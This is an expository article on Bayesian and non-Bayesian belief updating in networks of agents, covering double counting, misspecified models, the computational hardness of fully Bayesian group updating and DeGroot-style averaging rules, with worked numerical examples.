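# Bayesian and non-Bayesian belief updating in groups of agents: precision against robustness

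## What are Bayesian and non-Bayesian updating in a group of agents?

In group belief updating, several agents who each hold part of the evidence on a question revise their opinions based on what they observe and what they hear from one another. The agents may be people, sensors, robots or computer programs. Economists study this process as social learning, and engineers study it as data fusion or distributed hypothesis testing. In some models, agents apply Bayes' rule to everything they observe, including other agents' opinions. In others, agents use a simpler, non-Bayesian rule, such as averaging the opinions around them. A common claim is that these simpler agents trade precision for robustness, meaning that they learn less well than Bayesian agents when everyone's assumptions hold but suffer less when the assumptions fail. Whether this is true depends a good deal on how precision and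 robustness are defined.

Most of the literature shares one framework, which Mossel and Tamuz (2014) lay out for mathematicians in *Opinion Exchange Dynamics*. There is a state, which is an unknown fact with a known list of possible values, such as whether a drug works. Each agent receives a private signal, which is evidence about the state that no other agent sees. The agents form a network, and each hears only its neighbours. In the version that Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie (2017) use in *A Theory of Non-Bayesian Social Learning*, time runs in periods. A belief is a probability for each possible state. In each period, an agent first observes its neighbours' beliefs from the last period and then receives a new private signal. One agent may hear another without being heard in return, but a chain of links leads from every agent to every other, so information can in principle reach all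 of them. It may have to, because some agents receive signals that look the same under two different states, and they depend on others to tell the two apart.

In many economic models, agents see one another's actions but not their beliefs. A trader's bid might reveal the exact value the trader puts on an asset, or only whether the trader thinks it is overpriced. Mossel and Tamuz warn that models can have widely different outcomes even if they differ only in how much actions reveal.

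### Bayes' rule and log-odds

A Bayesian agent begins with a prior probability P(θ) for each hypothesis θ about the state. It also has a model, which includes the probability P(s | θ) of seeing signal s if θ is true. On seeing s, it moves to

P(θ | s) = P(θ) × P(s | θ) / Σ P(θ′) × P(s | θ′),

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses θ′ and only serves to make the new probabilities add up to one. With two hypotheses, A and B, the sum cancels from their ratio, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

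log [P(A | s) / P(B | s)] = log [P(A) / P(B)] + log [P(s | A) / P(s | B)].

The left-hand side is the log-odds of A against B. Zero means even chances, and a positive number favours A. The last term is the weight of the new evidence, and the weights of independent pieces of evidence add up. A signal that is right 70% of the time contributes log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85 in natural logarithms, when it points to A, and −0.85 when it points to B.

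Fully Bayesian updating in a group means conditioning in this way on everything an agent has observed, including what its neighbours' statements reveal about evidence elsewhere in the network. The formula stays the same, but P(s | θ) is much harder to calculate. When s is a neighbour's stated belief, the agent has to know how probable that statement was under each hypothesis. That depends on what the neighbour saw, whom the neighbour had listened to, and what those others had seen.

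### One signal or two?

Suppose two agents start from even chances and each reports a 70% probability for A, based on a signal that is right 70% of the time. If the two signals are independent, the pooled probability of A is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. This is equivalent to adding the agents' log-odds, 0.85 + 0.85. If the second agent has only repeated the first agent's signal, the reports are the same but there is only one piece of evidence, so the pooled probability is 70%.

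Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, turns this example into a small impossibility theorem. A rule that uses only the reports and their accuracy must return the same number in both situations, so it must be wrong in at least one. The best it can do is split the difference at about 77%, which is seven points off either way. A Bayesian who gives equal chances to copying and independence arrives at about 75%, which is the right belief given that uncertainty but matches neither 70% nor 84%. The agent doesn't know where the reports came from, and no method of combining them can supply that information.

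With that knowledge, a pair of agents can correct for the overlap. Ahmed (2019), in *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations*, gives the exact rule from sensor engineering. The agents multiply their two beliefs together and divide by the belief that their common information alone would support. In log-odds, they add the two beliefs and subtract the overlap. With a copied signal, that gives 0.85 + 0.85 − 0.85 = 0.85, which is still 70%. The divisor is hard to find in a general network because, as Ahmed notes, each agent must track the "pedigree" of every piece of information it sends or receives. Agents who fail to do so become overconfident because they count old information as new confirmation when it comes back to them.

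When one signal reaches an agent along several paths, the agent double-counts it if it updates as if every message were new. A Bayesian with the right model of the network avoids this by subtracting the redundancy. Oukaci, Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides (2026), in *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules*, therefore seem mistaken to list double counting among the drawbacks of fully Bayesian learning.

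Counting each source only once can also be a mistake, because reports from one source often have errors of their own, in which case a second report still adds information. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) consider a source that issues three reports, each right 65% of the time. When all three agree, they are worth three independent reports if their errors are uncorrelated, 1.70 if the correlation is 0.3, 1.27 if it is 0.6, and one if they are copies. The researchers then gave such reports to language models and told them to count each source once. When the errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their answers moved further from the exact Bayesian ones. For normally distributed errors, Bara shows that *m* reports with correlation ρ carry as much information as *m* / (1 + ρ(*m* − 1)) independent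 ones, so at a correlation of one third, 32 reports carry less information than three independent ones.

In the experiments in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019), many subjects made the first mistake. They ignored the double counting, and their beliefs swung too far. Bara measures the effect of the same mistake in software. A small language model read invented memos about a company and estimated its revenue, and a simple program pooled the estimates as if they were independent. With one estimate, the program's 95% intervals contained the true figure 94% of the time. With 32 estimates from the same memo, they contained it 26% of the time. A second program allowed for the shared memo, and its intervals contained the true figure between 85% and 94% of the time. When 16 estimates came from 16 separate memos, the two programs did equally well because the independence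 assumption was then correct.

### Rules that depart from Bayes

A non-Bayesian rule is any rule for revising beliefs that departs from full conditioning, usually by treating neighbours' beliefs in a fixed, simple way. For example, an agent might move to the average of its own and its neighbours' probabilities. Given two reports of 70%, it stays at 70%, whether or not one report was copied from the other.

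Non-Bayesian rules are not necessarily mistakes. Ortoleva (2024), in *Alternatives to Bayesian Updating*, surveys rules that depart from Bayes' rule even where that rule gives a definite answer, and attributes some to bias and others to agents who come to question their prior. On networks, the usual departure is what Molavi and colleagues call imperfect recall, in which an agent treats its neighbours' current beliefs as a complete summary of what they know and ignores how they formed those beliefs. In their model, the agent still applies Bayes' rule to its own private signals, so only its use of neighbours' beliefs is non-Bayesian.

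Theorists have long disagreed about whether to assume that agents are Bayesian or follow simple heuristics, and Mossel and Tamuz observe that both sides appeal to Occam's razor. Those who favor heuristics argue that a simple heuristic is a weak assumption about how people think. Those who favor Bayesian agents reply that there is only one Bayes' rule but many simple heuristics, so a theorist who may pick any heuristic can reverse-engineer almost any result. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) points out, however, that rationality is such a demanding assumption when agents interact repeatedly on a network that heuristic models are often more interesting.

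### When the model is wrong

The discussion so far has assumed that the Bayesian's model is correct. A model is misspecified when it leaves out the process that produces the observations. The error may concern the signals, as when a doctor misjudges how often a test gives false positives, or other agents, as when a listener mistakes two copies of one report for two independent reports. That listener can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still reach a belief of 84% when the correct belief is 70%.

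To see what misspecification does in the long run, one needs a measure of how badly a hypothesis predicts the data. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If outcomes *x* really occur with probabilities p(x) and a hypothesis assigns them probabilities q(x), the divergence is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)].

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. *Contagious Misinterpretations* (Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides, 2026) describes it as a directed measure of fit, and swapping p and q generally changes its value. It also doesn't always agree with ordinary distance. If an event happens 10% of the time, a forecast of 1% is closer in percentage points than a forecast of 20%, but its divergence is about four times as large (0.14 against 0.04), because the lower forecast makes the event far too surprising when it occurs.

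In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk proved a theorem about where a Bayesian's beliefs settle when its model is wrong. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) restates the theorem for a finite list of candidate hypotheses. If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and the agent starts by giving every candidate a positive probability, then with probability one its belief concentrates on the candidate or candidates with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. If a single candidate is closest, the agent becomes certain of it, even if it is false.

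For example, an agent might watch tosses of a fair coin but believe that the chance of heads is either 0.3 or 0.6. The divergences are about 0.087 for 0.3 and 0.020 for 0.6, so belief settles on 0.6. Each head doubles the odds in favour of 0.6 and each tail multiplies them by 4/7, so one of each multiplies them by 8/7. On average, the log-odds grow by 0.067 per toss, which is the difference between the two divergences. After 100 tosses, the agent still favours 0.3 in about one run in seven. After 1,000 tosses, this happens in fewer than one run in two thousand, and the typical agent is practically certain that the chance of heads is 0.6, even though the coin is fair.

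An agent that put two thirds of its belief on 0.6 and one third on 0.3 would correctly predict heads with probability one half. A Bayesian agent would not keep those beliefs, because Bayes' rule compares the candidates only with each other. Since 0.6 fits the tosses better than 0.3, the agent's belief shifts toward 0.6 as tosses accumulate.

When several candidates are equally close to the truth, belief may never settle among them. Berk (1966) gave an example in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) makes a similar point with a coin whose probability of heads is assumed to be either 0.2 or 0.8. If the coin is fair, both candidates are equally far from the truth, yet each head multiplies the odds for 0.8 by four and each tail divides them by four. An ordinary run of 55 heads in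 100 tosses leaves the agent about a million to one in favour of 0.8, and a run with 55 tails would leave it just as sure of 0.2.

Later work extends Berk's result beyond short lists of candidates. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) covers models with infinitely many parameters, and *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) covers learners whose actions affect the data they see.

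Some non-Bayesian agents can also be described as Bayesians with a misspecified model. For one family of non-Bayesian rules, Bervoets and colleagues construct a second set of hypotheses under which an ordinary Bayesian would make exactly the same updates. We can therefore infer little about how well an agent will do from whether it is called Bayesian, and have to look at the errors it makes and the conditions under which it makes them.

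### Precision and robustness

Precision here means how close beliefs get to the truth, and how fast, when the model is right. (Statisticians also use the word more narrowly, for the inverse of a variance.) Molavi and colleagues measure the speed as the rate at which agents rule out the incorrect states, and KL divergence is again the natural measure. For a single Bayesian who receives independent 70% signals, the log-odds on the truth rise by an average of 0.34 per signal. Ten signals, seven of them right, leave odds of about 30 to 1 on the truth.

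Robustness means how little beliefs deteriorate under a particular kind of error, so the term is of little use unless the writer specifies the error. *Decision-Theoretic Robustness for Network Models* (2026) distinguishes two senses. Much of network science studies what happens when someone deletes or rewires links in the network. The second sense concerns how much decisions degrade when the network is intact but the analyst's model of it is only roughly correct. A method could be robust in one sense and not the other.

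When two agents both report 70%, averaging is fully robust against undisclosed copying, but its answer is 14 points too low if the reports are independent. If one of the two copied the other and a third, independent agent reports 30%, the right answer is 50%. Averaging gives 57%, and treating all three reports as independent gives 70%, so averaging is still safer but no longer immune to copying. A different fault is a single automated account that always repeats one opinion. *Granular DeGroot Dynamics* (2021) shows that under repeated averaging, everyone in a finite connected network ends up with that account's opinion, however many honest agents there are.

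Bayesian agents vary just as much in how well they cope with a wrong model. The agent with the fair coin had a badly wrong model but forecast 60% instead of 50%, an error that is tolerable for many purposes. However, *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) recounts that in a social setting Frick, Iijima and Ishii studied in 2020, arbitrarily small misperceptions of what other agents are like can leave everyone certain of a false state.

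## Can a group of agents carry out fully Bayesian updating?

To learn from a neighbour's statement, a Bayesian agent has to work out which private signals could have led to it. Groups whose agents can do this learn very well, but the computation it takes can grow extremely fast with the size of the group. Only some kinds of network and signal are known to avoid this growth.

*Bayesian Decision Making in Groups Is Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2017) studies the calculation in a simple setting. Each agent receives one private signal at the start, and no further evidence arrives. In every round, all the agents make announcements simultaneously and then hear what their neighbours announced. In one version they vote for the hypothesis they think more likely, and in another they state their full beliefs. They announce honestly, without trying to influence later rounds. They know the whole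 network and how reliable everyone's signals are, and they know that everyone else is a Bayesian who knows these things too.

### The first three rounds

Let w_i be the weight of agent i's own signal in log-odds. If everyone starts from even chances, agent i's log-odds in round 0 are simply w_i. When only two signals are possible, a vote in round 0 gives away which one the voter saw, so each agent can add its neighbours' weights to its own:

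log-odds of agent i in round 1 = w_i + Σ w_j,

where the sum runs over i's neighbours j. This sum counts nothing twice, because the signals are independent and each neighbour has so far spoken only for itself.

By round 2, the neighbours have listened to others. Suppose Lena, Max and Nora stand in a line, so Max hears both of the others and they hear only him. Each has a signal that is right 70% of the time. After round 0, Max knows all three signals, and in round 1 he votes with the majority of them. Lena then has to decide what to infer from his second vote.

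If Lena's signal and Max's both pointed to A, Max would have cast his second vote for A whatever Nora saw. The vote gives Lena no new information, so she should stay at 84%. If she mistook it for a new signal, she would move to 93%. If Lena's signal pointed to A but Max's pointed to B, Nora's signal broke the tie. Lena can then infer from Max's second vote for A that Nora's signal also pointed to A, and she should move from 50% to 70%. Lena can tell whether the vote adds nothing or as much as a whole signal only by reconstructing what Max had heard when he cast it.

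In the first case, Nora's signal never reaches Lena. If the signal pointed to B, Max and Nora end up 70% confident in A while Lena stays at 84%, and all three keep voting for A.

Stating full beliefs would solve this particular problem. Lena could find Nora's weight by subtracting Max's round 0 log-odds and her own weight from his round 1 log-odds. The subtraction fails when two neighbours share a source that the agent cannot hear. In an example from Hązła and colleagues, an observer hears two neighbours, one of whom hears sources 1 and 2 while the other hears sources 2 and 3. The observer can recover w_1 + w_2 and w_2 + w_3 from their statements, but it needs w_1 + w_2 + w_3, which it cannot get by adding and subtracting those sums.

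The observer instead has to work out which signals could have produced the two sums. With signals that are 70% accurate, if both sums are zero, the three sources saw either A, B, A or B, A, B. The first pattern favours A by one signal and the second favours B by one signal, so the observer should conclude that the three sources together favour neither hypothesis. If both sums equal 1.69, all three sources saw A and the correct total is 2.54. Adding the two sums would give 3.39, because source 2 would be counted twice.

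### What ideal Bayesians achieve

A considerable benefit of fully Bayesian updating is that it can guarantee agreement. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that two Bayesians with the same prior cannot "agree to disagree". If their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. Aaronson notes in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) that the result holds even if neither has any idea what evidence the other has.

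Aumann's theorem applies once two agents' probabilities are common knowledge. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that the agents can reach this point by taking turns announcing their current probabilities. Each announcement may rule out some possible states of the world. If there are finitely many states, the announcements must eventually stop ruling any out, and from then on both probabilities are common knowledge and therefore equal.

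Such conversations would look odd to an outsider. In Aaronson's example, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice, having heard him, says 90%. A Bayesian Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, since he will have everything her figure implies plus whatever he knew before. People might instead expect him to move a little out of politeness.

Agents can agree without having used all their evidence. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin in private and want to know whether the coins match. After seeing their own coin, each puts the probability of a match at 50%, and hearing the other say 50% changes nothing. They agree at once but never learn the answer, which they could find by telling each other how their coins landed.

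Large groups do much better when each agent's signal provides separate evidence about the state. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2012), in *Asymptotic Learning on Bayesian Social Networks*, studied agents who repeatedly vote for one of two equally likely states. Given the state, their signals are independent and identically distributed, and they vary enough that no single belief has positive probability, which prevents ties. If the network is connected and listening is mutual, the probability that every agent ends up voting for the true state approaches one as the group grows. This holds for any such network, even if no agent has a strong signal.

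The proof first shows that the agents end up agreeing. In an infinite network, agents in distant regions reach their conclusions almost independently, given the state. Since these conclusions are nearly independent yet always the same, they must be determined by the state, which is what the regions have in common. The result then extends to large finite networks.

Agents can fail to learn the true state when listening is not mutual. Mossel and colleagues describe a "royal family" of five agents who all watch one another. The commoners stand in a long chain, and each watches the royals and its immediate neighbours. One royal watches one commoner, so information can in principle travel from anyone to anyone. Suppose all signals are equally strong and right 60% of the time. About 1% of the time, all five royals start out wrong, and their votes outweigh everything a commoner can see. Everyone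 then votes for the wrong state permanently. This is just as likely with a hundred million commoners as with a hundred. The theorem extends to one-way listening if agents have a limited number of neighbours and every link has a short return path, but the royal family's network lacks these short return paths.

Much of this was difficult to prove because Bayesian updates are hard to follow. According to *From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning* (2011), earlier work had established learning in this model only for the complete graph, where everyone hears everyone, because the updates are simpler there.

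### Working through the possibilities

A method that Hązła and colleagues call iterated elimination of infeasible signals always gives the right answer. A signal profile assigns one possible signal to every agent in the network. The agent starts with all the profiles that contain its own signal. After each round, it works out what its neighbours would have announced under each remaining profile, and eliminates the profiles that conflict with what it actually heard. It then calculates its belief using Bayes' rule, with the surviving profiles as the evidence.

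This is easy for Lena. Three agents have eight possible signal profiles, and four of them contain her signal. Max's first vote narrows these to two. His second vote leaves one if it reveals Nora's signal and two if it doesn't.

Predicting the announcements takes the most computation. To know what Max would have said under some profile, Lena has to know which profiles he would still have considered possible at that point, which depends on what he would have heard from Nora, and so on. She therefore has to run the elimination for other agents as well as for herself, for every profile. For n agents with M possible signals each, m hypotheses and A possible actions, the running time grows as n² × M^(2n−1) × m × A. With two signals, two hypotheses and two actions, and ignoring constant factors, ten agents require about 200 million steps. Thirty agents require about 2 × 10²¹, which would take a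 computer that performs a billion steps a second more than 60,000 years. Each additional agent multiplies the work by a little more than four. The memory needed also grows exponentially.

If no agent is influenced, directly or indirectly, by more than some fixed number of others, each one can ignore the rest of the network, so Bayesian updating stays manageable however large the whole group becomes. An organisation that grows by adding separate small teams is one example.

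### Is there a faster way?

Economists had long assumed that these calculations were intractable and had cited this as a reason to study simpler rules. Hązła and colleagues were not aware of any earlier proof. Their proof is a reduction, the standard tool of complexity theory. It shows how to translate any instance of a problem that computer scientists already believe to be hard into an instance of the new problem. A fast method for the new problem would then also solve the old one.

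The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check, even if it's slow to find. "Quick" means in polynomial time, where the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield polynomial-time methods for everything in NP. Most computer scientists think no such method exists, but this question, known as P versus NP, remains open.

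Hązła and colleagues start from a problem about graphs, which are sets of points with some pairs joined by lines. A vertex cover is a set of points that includes at least one end of every line. For graphs with n points, it is NP-hard to tell those that have a cover of at most 0.85n points from those in which every cover has at least 0.999n.

To represent such a graph as a group discussion, they place a source agent at each point and a listener on each line. Each listener hears the two sources at its ends, and an observer hears all the listeners. A source's signal points to A 40% of the time if A is true and 30% of the time if B is true. If a listener's two sources disagree, it leans towards A, because their signals are more likely if A is true (0.4 × 0.6) than if B is true (0.3 × 0.7). A listener therefore votes for A in round 1 whenever at least one of its sources voted for A in round 0.

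Suppose the observer hears every listener vote for A. The sources that saw signals for A must then form a vertex cover, because every line has at least one of them at an end. If the graph has only large covers, at least 0.999n sources saw A, which is strong evidence for A. If the graph has a small cover, very probably at most 0.998n did, because signals for A are the less common kind under both hypotheses, which makes smaller covers far more probable than larger ones. The difference is slight per source but adds up across the network. One further agent gives the observer just enough evidence for B that the observer favors A in the first case and B in the second.

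The observer should therefore be nearly certain of A if all covers are large and nearly certain of B if a small one exists. With 100,000 points, the correct odds are more than a billion to one in one direction or the other. To know which, the observer has to solve the covering problem in round 2, only one round after the log-odds simply added up. Calculating the belief only roughly doesn't avoid the problem, because an approximation good enough to tell near-certainty of A from near-certainty of B would also solve the covering problem.

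Hązła and colleagues prove that the problem is also NP-hard when the agents state their full beliefs. Their proof uses the exact cover problem, which is to choose sets from a given list so that every element belongs to exactly one chosen set. The observer's correct belief is again close to certainty in one direction if a solution exists and in the other if it doesn't.

*Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (2018), by the same researchers, Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, shows that longer discussions in which agents vote are probably harder still. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and, most experts believe, much more. A typical PSPACE problem is to decide who wins a game with perfect play, which means checking whether there is a first move such that, for every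 reply, there is a further move, and so on to the end. The researchers build networks in which each additional turn of the game takes two more rounds of discussion. The final observer's vote shows which player has a winning strategy, and the correct belief is again close to certainty one way or the other.

For agents who state their beliefs to unlimited precision, the second paper also proves #P-hardness (pronounced "sharp P"). Problems in #P involve counting solutions, which can be hard even when finding a single solution is easy. This is true of the logical formulas used in the proof, which are made of two-part clauses. If a formula has N variables and S of the 2^N possible assignments satisfy it, the observer's odds in round 2 are extremely close to S / 2^N, so reading the odds to enough digits reveals the number of solutions. However, neighbouring counts give almost the same odds, so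 this proof does not show that approximating the odds is hard. The exact-cover result does show this, though for the weaker class NP.

These results all concern the worst case. Hązła and colleagues designed the networks to be difficult, and the announcements their observers hear would occur with exponentially small probability. It is an open question whether the calculation is hard for signals that a group is reasonably likely to receive. The results are good evidence that no general method works quickly on every network, but they don't show that the calculation will be hard for a particular jury or set of sensors.

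The difficulty extends to networks where Bayesian learning would succeed. Hązła and colleagues point out that their constructions also work when listening is mutual and signals are continuous, as in the theorem of Mossel, Sly and Tamuz. Ideal agents in a large network of this kind would almost surely learn the truth, but real agents may have no feasible way to calculate their votes.

### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

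NP-hardness implies that no polynomial-time method exists unless P equals NP. It doesn't settle whether the time must grow exponentially, as it does for the elimination method, or could grow at some intermediate rate. Until recently there was a standard argument that the growth must be exponential, based on 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to variables satisfies a list of three-part clauses. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every method for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is some positive constant.

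The second paper's reduction from 3-SAT turns a formula with N variables and M clauses into a network whose size is proportional to N + M. An observer in round 2 is nearly certain of one state if the formula has a solution and of the other if it has none. Because the network is not much larger than the formula, a method that computed the observer's belief in less than exponential time would also solve 3-SAT in less than exponential time. If this hypothesis is true, then, Bayesian agents sometimes need exponential time.

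This argument failed in October 2026, when AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis it relied on. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method that solves 3-SAT and counts the solutions in time that grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every positive c. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives OpenAI's bound as roughly 2^(n log log n / √(log n)), up to a constant in the exponent. That is less than exponential but still far more than polynomial.

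The 3-SAT reduction no longer implies an exponential lower bound for group updating. The bound could still be true, because losing the premise doesn't make the conclusion false, as Fortnow says of other results that rested on the hypothesis. The proofs of NP-, PSPACE- and #P-hardness don't use the hypothesis, so they are unaffected.

The new algorithms also don't give Bayesian agents a fast method. The reduction from 3-SAT to group updating shows how to use updating to solve 3-SAT. To benefit from a better 3-SAT algorithm, one would have to translate updating into 3-SAT without creating many new variables. *Computational Complexity* makes the same point about the travelling salesman problem, which the refutation doesn't speed up because translating it into 3-SAT takes too many variables. A belief in round 2 is a weighted count of signal profiles, so the counting version may one day help in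 networks where each agent hears only a few others, but someone would first have to work this out. Even then the gain could be purely theoretical. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes any input that fits in a computer.

### Networks and signals that make it easy

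Hązła and colleagues call a network transitive if every agent also hears everyone its neighbours hear, so nobody has to guess what a neighbour has heard. The simplest example is the complete graph, for which Mossel and Tamuz had already found an efficient method for votes. Another is a queue in which each person hears everyone ahead. In these networks an agent can keep a separate list of possible signals for each neighbour instead of a list of profiles for the whole group. After each round it crosses out the signals that would have led that neighbour to announce something else. The running time grows as A × m × n² × M². For the 30 agents, this is about 14,000 steps, compared with about 2 × 10²¹ in the general case.

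Agents that state their full beliefs can update with less computation. Subtraction works whenever no agent outside an agent's own neighbourhood can reach it through two different neighbours. Each round, the agent takes the change in each neighbour's log-odds, removes anything it has already heard directly, and adds the rest to its own. A tree always satisfies the condition, because only one path joins any two of its members. In the earlier example with three sources, if a link is added so that the observer hears source 2 directly, it knows how much to subtract and can use simple arithmetic instead of searching through cases. Hązła and colleagues call a network transparent if each agent's belief always equals the sum of the signals that could have reached it by then. In these networks, the calculation takes on the order of n³ steps.

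The type of signal can help as much as the shape of the network. In *Efficient Bayesian Learning in Social Networks with Gaussian Estimators* (2010), Mossel, Olsman and Tamuz study agents who want to estimate a number and who each receive the true value plus normally distributed noise. When agents announce their estimates, each announcement is a weighted sum of signals, so a listener can treat it as a linear equation and never has to list possible signal profiles.

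In the network with the shared source, the observer again learns only the sum of signals 1 and 2 and the sum of signals 2 and 3. If the noise is equally large for each source, the best estimate is the two sums added together and divided by four, which gives source 2 twice the influence of each other source. This estimate is as informative as 2.67 independent signals, compared with three if the observer had heard every source. A little information is lost because source 2 has too much influence, but the calculation takes one line.

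According to Hązła and colleagues, agents in the Gaussian model need only polynomial time on any network. They converge within a number of rounds proportional to the number of agents times the network's diameter (the longest distance between any two agents). When agents only vote between two hypotheses, the best known guarantee for n agents is convergence within n × 2^n rounds. That is about 32 billion rounds for 30 agents, though nobody knows whether a group could take that long.

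These special cases cover many engineered systems, in which a designer can arrange sensors in a tree or assume normally distributed noise. They apply less well to people, whose acquaintances overlap in unknown ways. Agents who cannot arrange the network or trace the sources of their information usually rely on a simpler rule, such as averaging.

### Settling for approximate agreement

The problem also becomes easier if the agents only need to agree approximately. Aaronson considered two Bayesians with a common prior who exchange messages about a quantity between 0 and 1. He found that on the order of 1/(δε²) messages are enough to bring their estimates within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, averaged over everything the prior allows, even if each message has only two bits. For estimates within 0.1 of each other nine times out of ten, that is on the order of a thousand messages.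 This number does not depend on how much the two agents know.

The result extends to networks of N agents. If a message can get from any agent to any other in at most d steps, on the order of Nd²/(δε²) messages will bring every pair within ε of each other with the same probability. With ten agents and d = 3, the number of messages rises from a thousand to 90,000.

Besides exchanging messages, the agents have to work out what to say. Aaronson proposed that two agents estimate their beliefs by random sampling. An estimate can fall on the boundary between two possible messages, where a tiny sampling error would change what the agent says, so he had the agents add a little random noise to their messages to hide small errors. Nobody who examined the transcript could then tell them from perfect Bayesians. The number of samples doesn't depend on how much the agents know, but it is exponential in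 1/(δ³ε⁶). For the modest accuracy above, that exponent is on the order of a billion, and Aaronson acknowledges that the procedure is not practical.

Aaronson concluded that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement. If honest people still disagree, he argued, we should look again at whether they share a prior. Hązła and colleagues suggest instead that disagreement may persist because the calculations are intractable in a network. The theorems are compatible because they cover different cases. Aaronson's computational result concerns two agents, assumes that each can easily draw samples consistent with what it initially knows, and allows the conversation to fail in a fraction δ of cases. The hardness proofs concern networks and use histories that are much rarer than any reasonable δ. Neither result settles the case that matters most for real groups, which is many agents with ordinary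 evidence.

Aaronson's guarantee also covers only agreement, and the two people with the coins agree before they speak. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) shows that agreement brings accuracy as well when the agents' evidence consists of substitutes, which roughly means that one agent's evidence is less useful the more one knows of the other's. (The coin tosses are the reverse, since each is useless without the other.) With substitutes, any protocol that leads two agents to agree also brings them close to what they would believe after pooling all their evidence. Reaching an accuracy of ε takes on the order of 1/ε³ bits with Aaronson's protocol, and on the order of log(1/ε) with a better one.

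Without some such condition, talking until everyone agrees can be inefficient. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies agents who exchange views on the best action before someone acts on their advice. Agents who keep announcing their preferred action until they agree may need arbitrarily many bits, even when a short exchange of the right kind would be enough. The value of the action they settle on can also fall exponentially as the number of bits the problem requires increases.

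## Which simpler rules do agents use, and when do these find the truth?

The best-known simple rule comes from the statistician Morris DeGroot, who proposed it in 1974. Each agent places fixed weights on itself and its neighbours, and in every round it moves to the weighted average of their beliefs:

p_i(t+1) = Σ T_ij × p_j(t).

Here p_j(t) is agent j's belief in round t, T_ij is the weight agent i places on agent j, and each agent's weights add up to one. The belief can be a probability or an estimate of some number. (In the Friedkin–Johnsen variant, agents also keep a fixed weight on their own initial opinion.)

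Agents who follow the log-linear rule average log-odds instead of probabilities. When no new evidence arrives, agent i moves to

log-odds_i(t+1) = Σ a_ij × log-odds_j(t),

where the a_ij are again weights. An agent gets the same result by taking a weighted geometric mean of the probabilities for each hypothesis and rescaling them to add up to one. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides use this change of scale to analyse agents who pool their interpretations of the evidence as well as their beliefs.

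### Two rounds of each rule

Suppose Lena, Max and Nora again stand in a line, with Max in the middle, but their evidence now differs in strength. Lena's signal points to A and is right 99% of the time. Max has no evidence. Nora's signal points to B and is right 70% of the time. No further signals arrive, and each person gives equal weight to every belief they can see, including their own. A Bayesian with all the evidence would add log-odds of 4.60, 0 and −0.85 and put the probability of A at 97.7%.

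| Probability of A | Lena | Max | Nora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 99% | 50% | 30% |
| DeGroot, round 1 | 74.5% | 59.7% | 40.0% |
| DeGroot, round 2 | 67.1% | 58.1% | 49.8% |
| DeGroot, in the end | 58.3% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| Log-linear, round 1 | 90.9% | 77.7% | 39.6% |
| Log-linear, round 2 | 85.5% | 73.9% | 60.2% |
| Log-linear, in the end | 74.5% | 74.5% | 74.5% |

The log-linear rule does better here because it gives strong evidence more of the weight it deserves. In log-odds, Lena's signal is more than five times as strong as Nora's. In probabilities, Lena's belief is 49 points from even chances and Nora's is 20, so Lena's moves the average only about two and a half times as far.

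Both final answers are still much too low. A Bayesian adds independent evidence, while these agents average it, so three agents end up with roughly a third of the log-odds they should have. Multiplying the final log-odds by three would bring the log-linear answer to 96%. The remaining gap is due to Max, who has no evidence but holds the most influential position in the line.

### When is a crowd wise?

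Repeated averaging leads everyone in a connected network to the same belief, unless the agents get caught in a cycle. For example, two agents who each adopt the other's last belief will swap beliefs forever. This can't happen if at least one agent puts some weight on its own belief. The final belief is a weighted average of the initial ones, and an agent's weight in it is called its influence. Agents have a lot of influence if influential agents listen to them. When listening is mutual and each agent gives equal weight to every belief it averages, an agent's influence is proportional to the number of beliefs it averages. Max averages three beliefs and the other two agents average two each, so he has 3/7 of the influence and they have 2/7 each.

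Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, asked when DeGroot averaging works in large groups. In their model, each agent starts with an estimate of a true value, and the errors are independent with mean zero. They call a growing society wise if the estimate its members finally agree on gets arbitrarily close to the truth, with probability approaching one. They proved that a society is wise if and only if the influence of its most influential agent shrinks to zero as the society grows.

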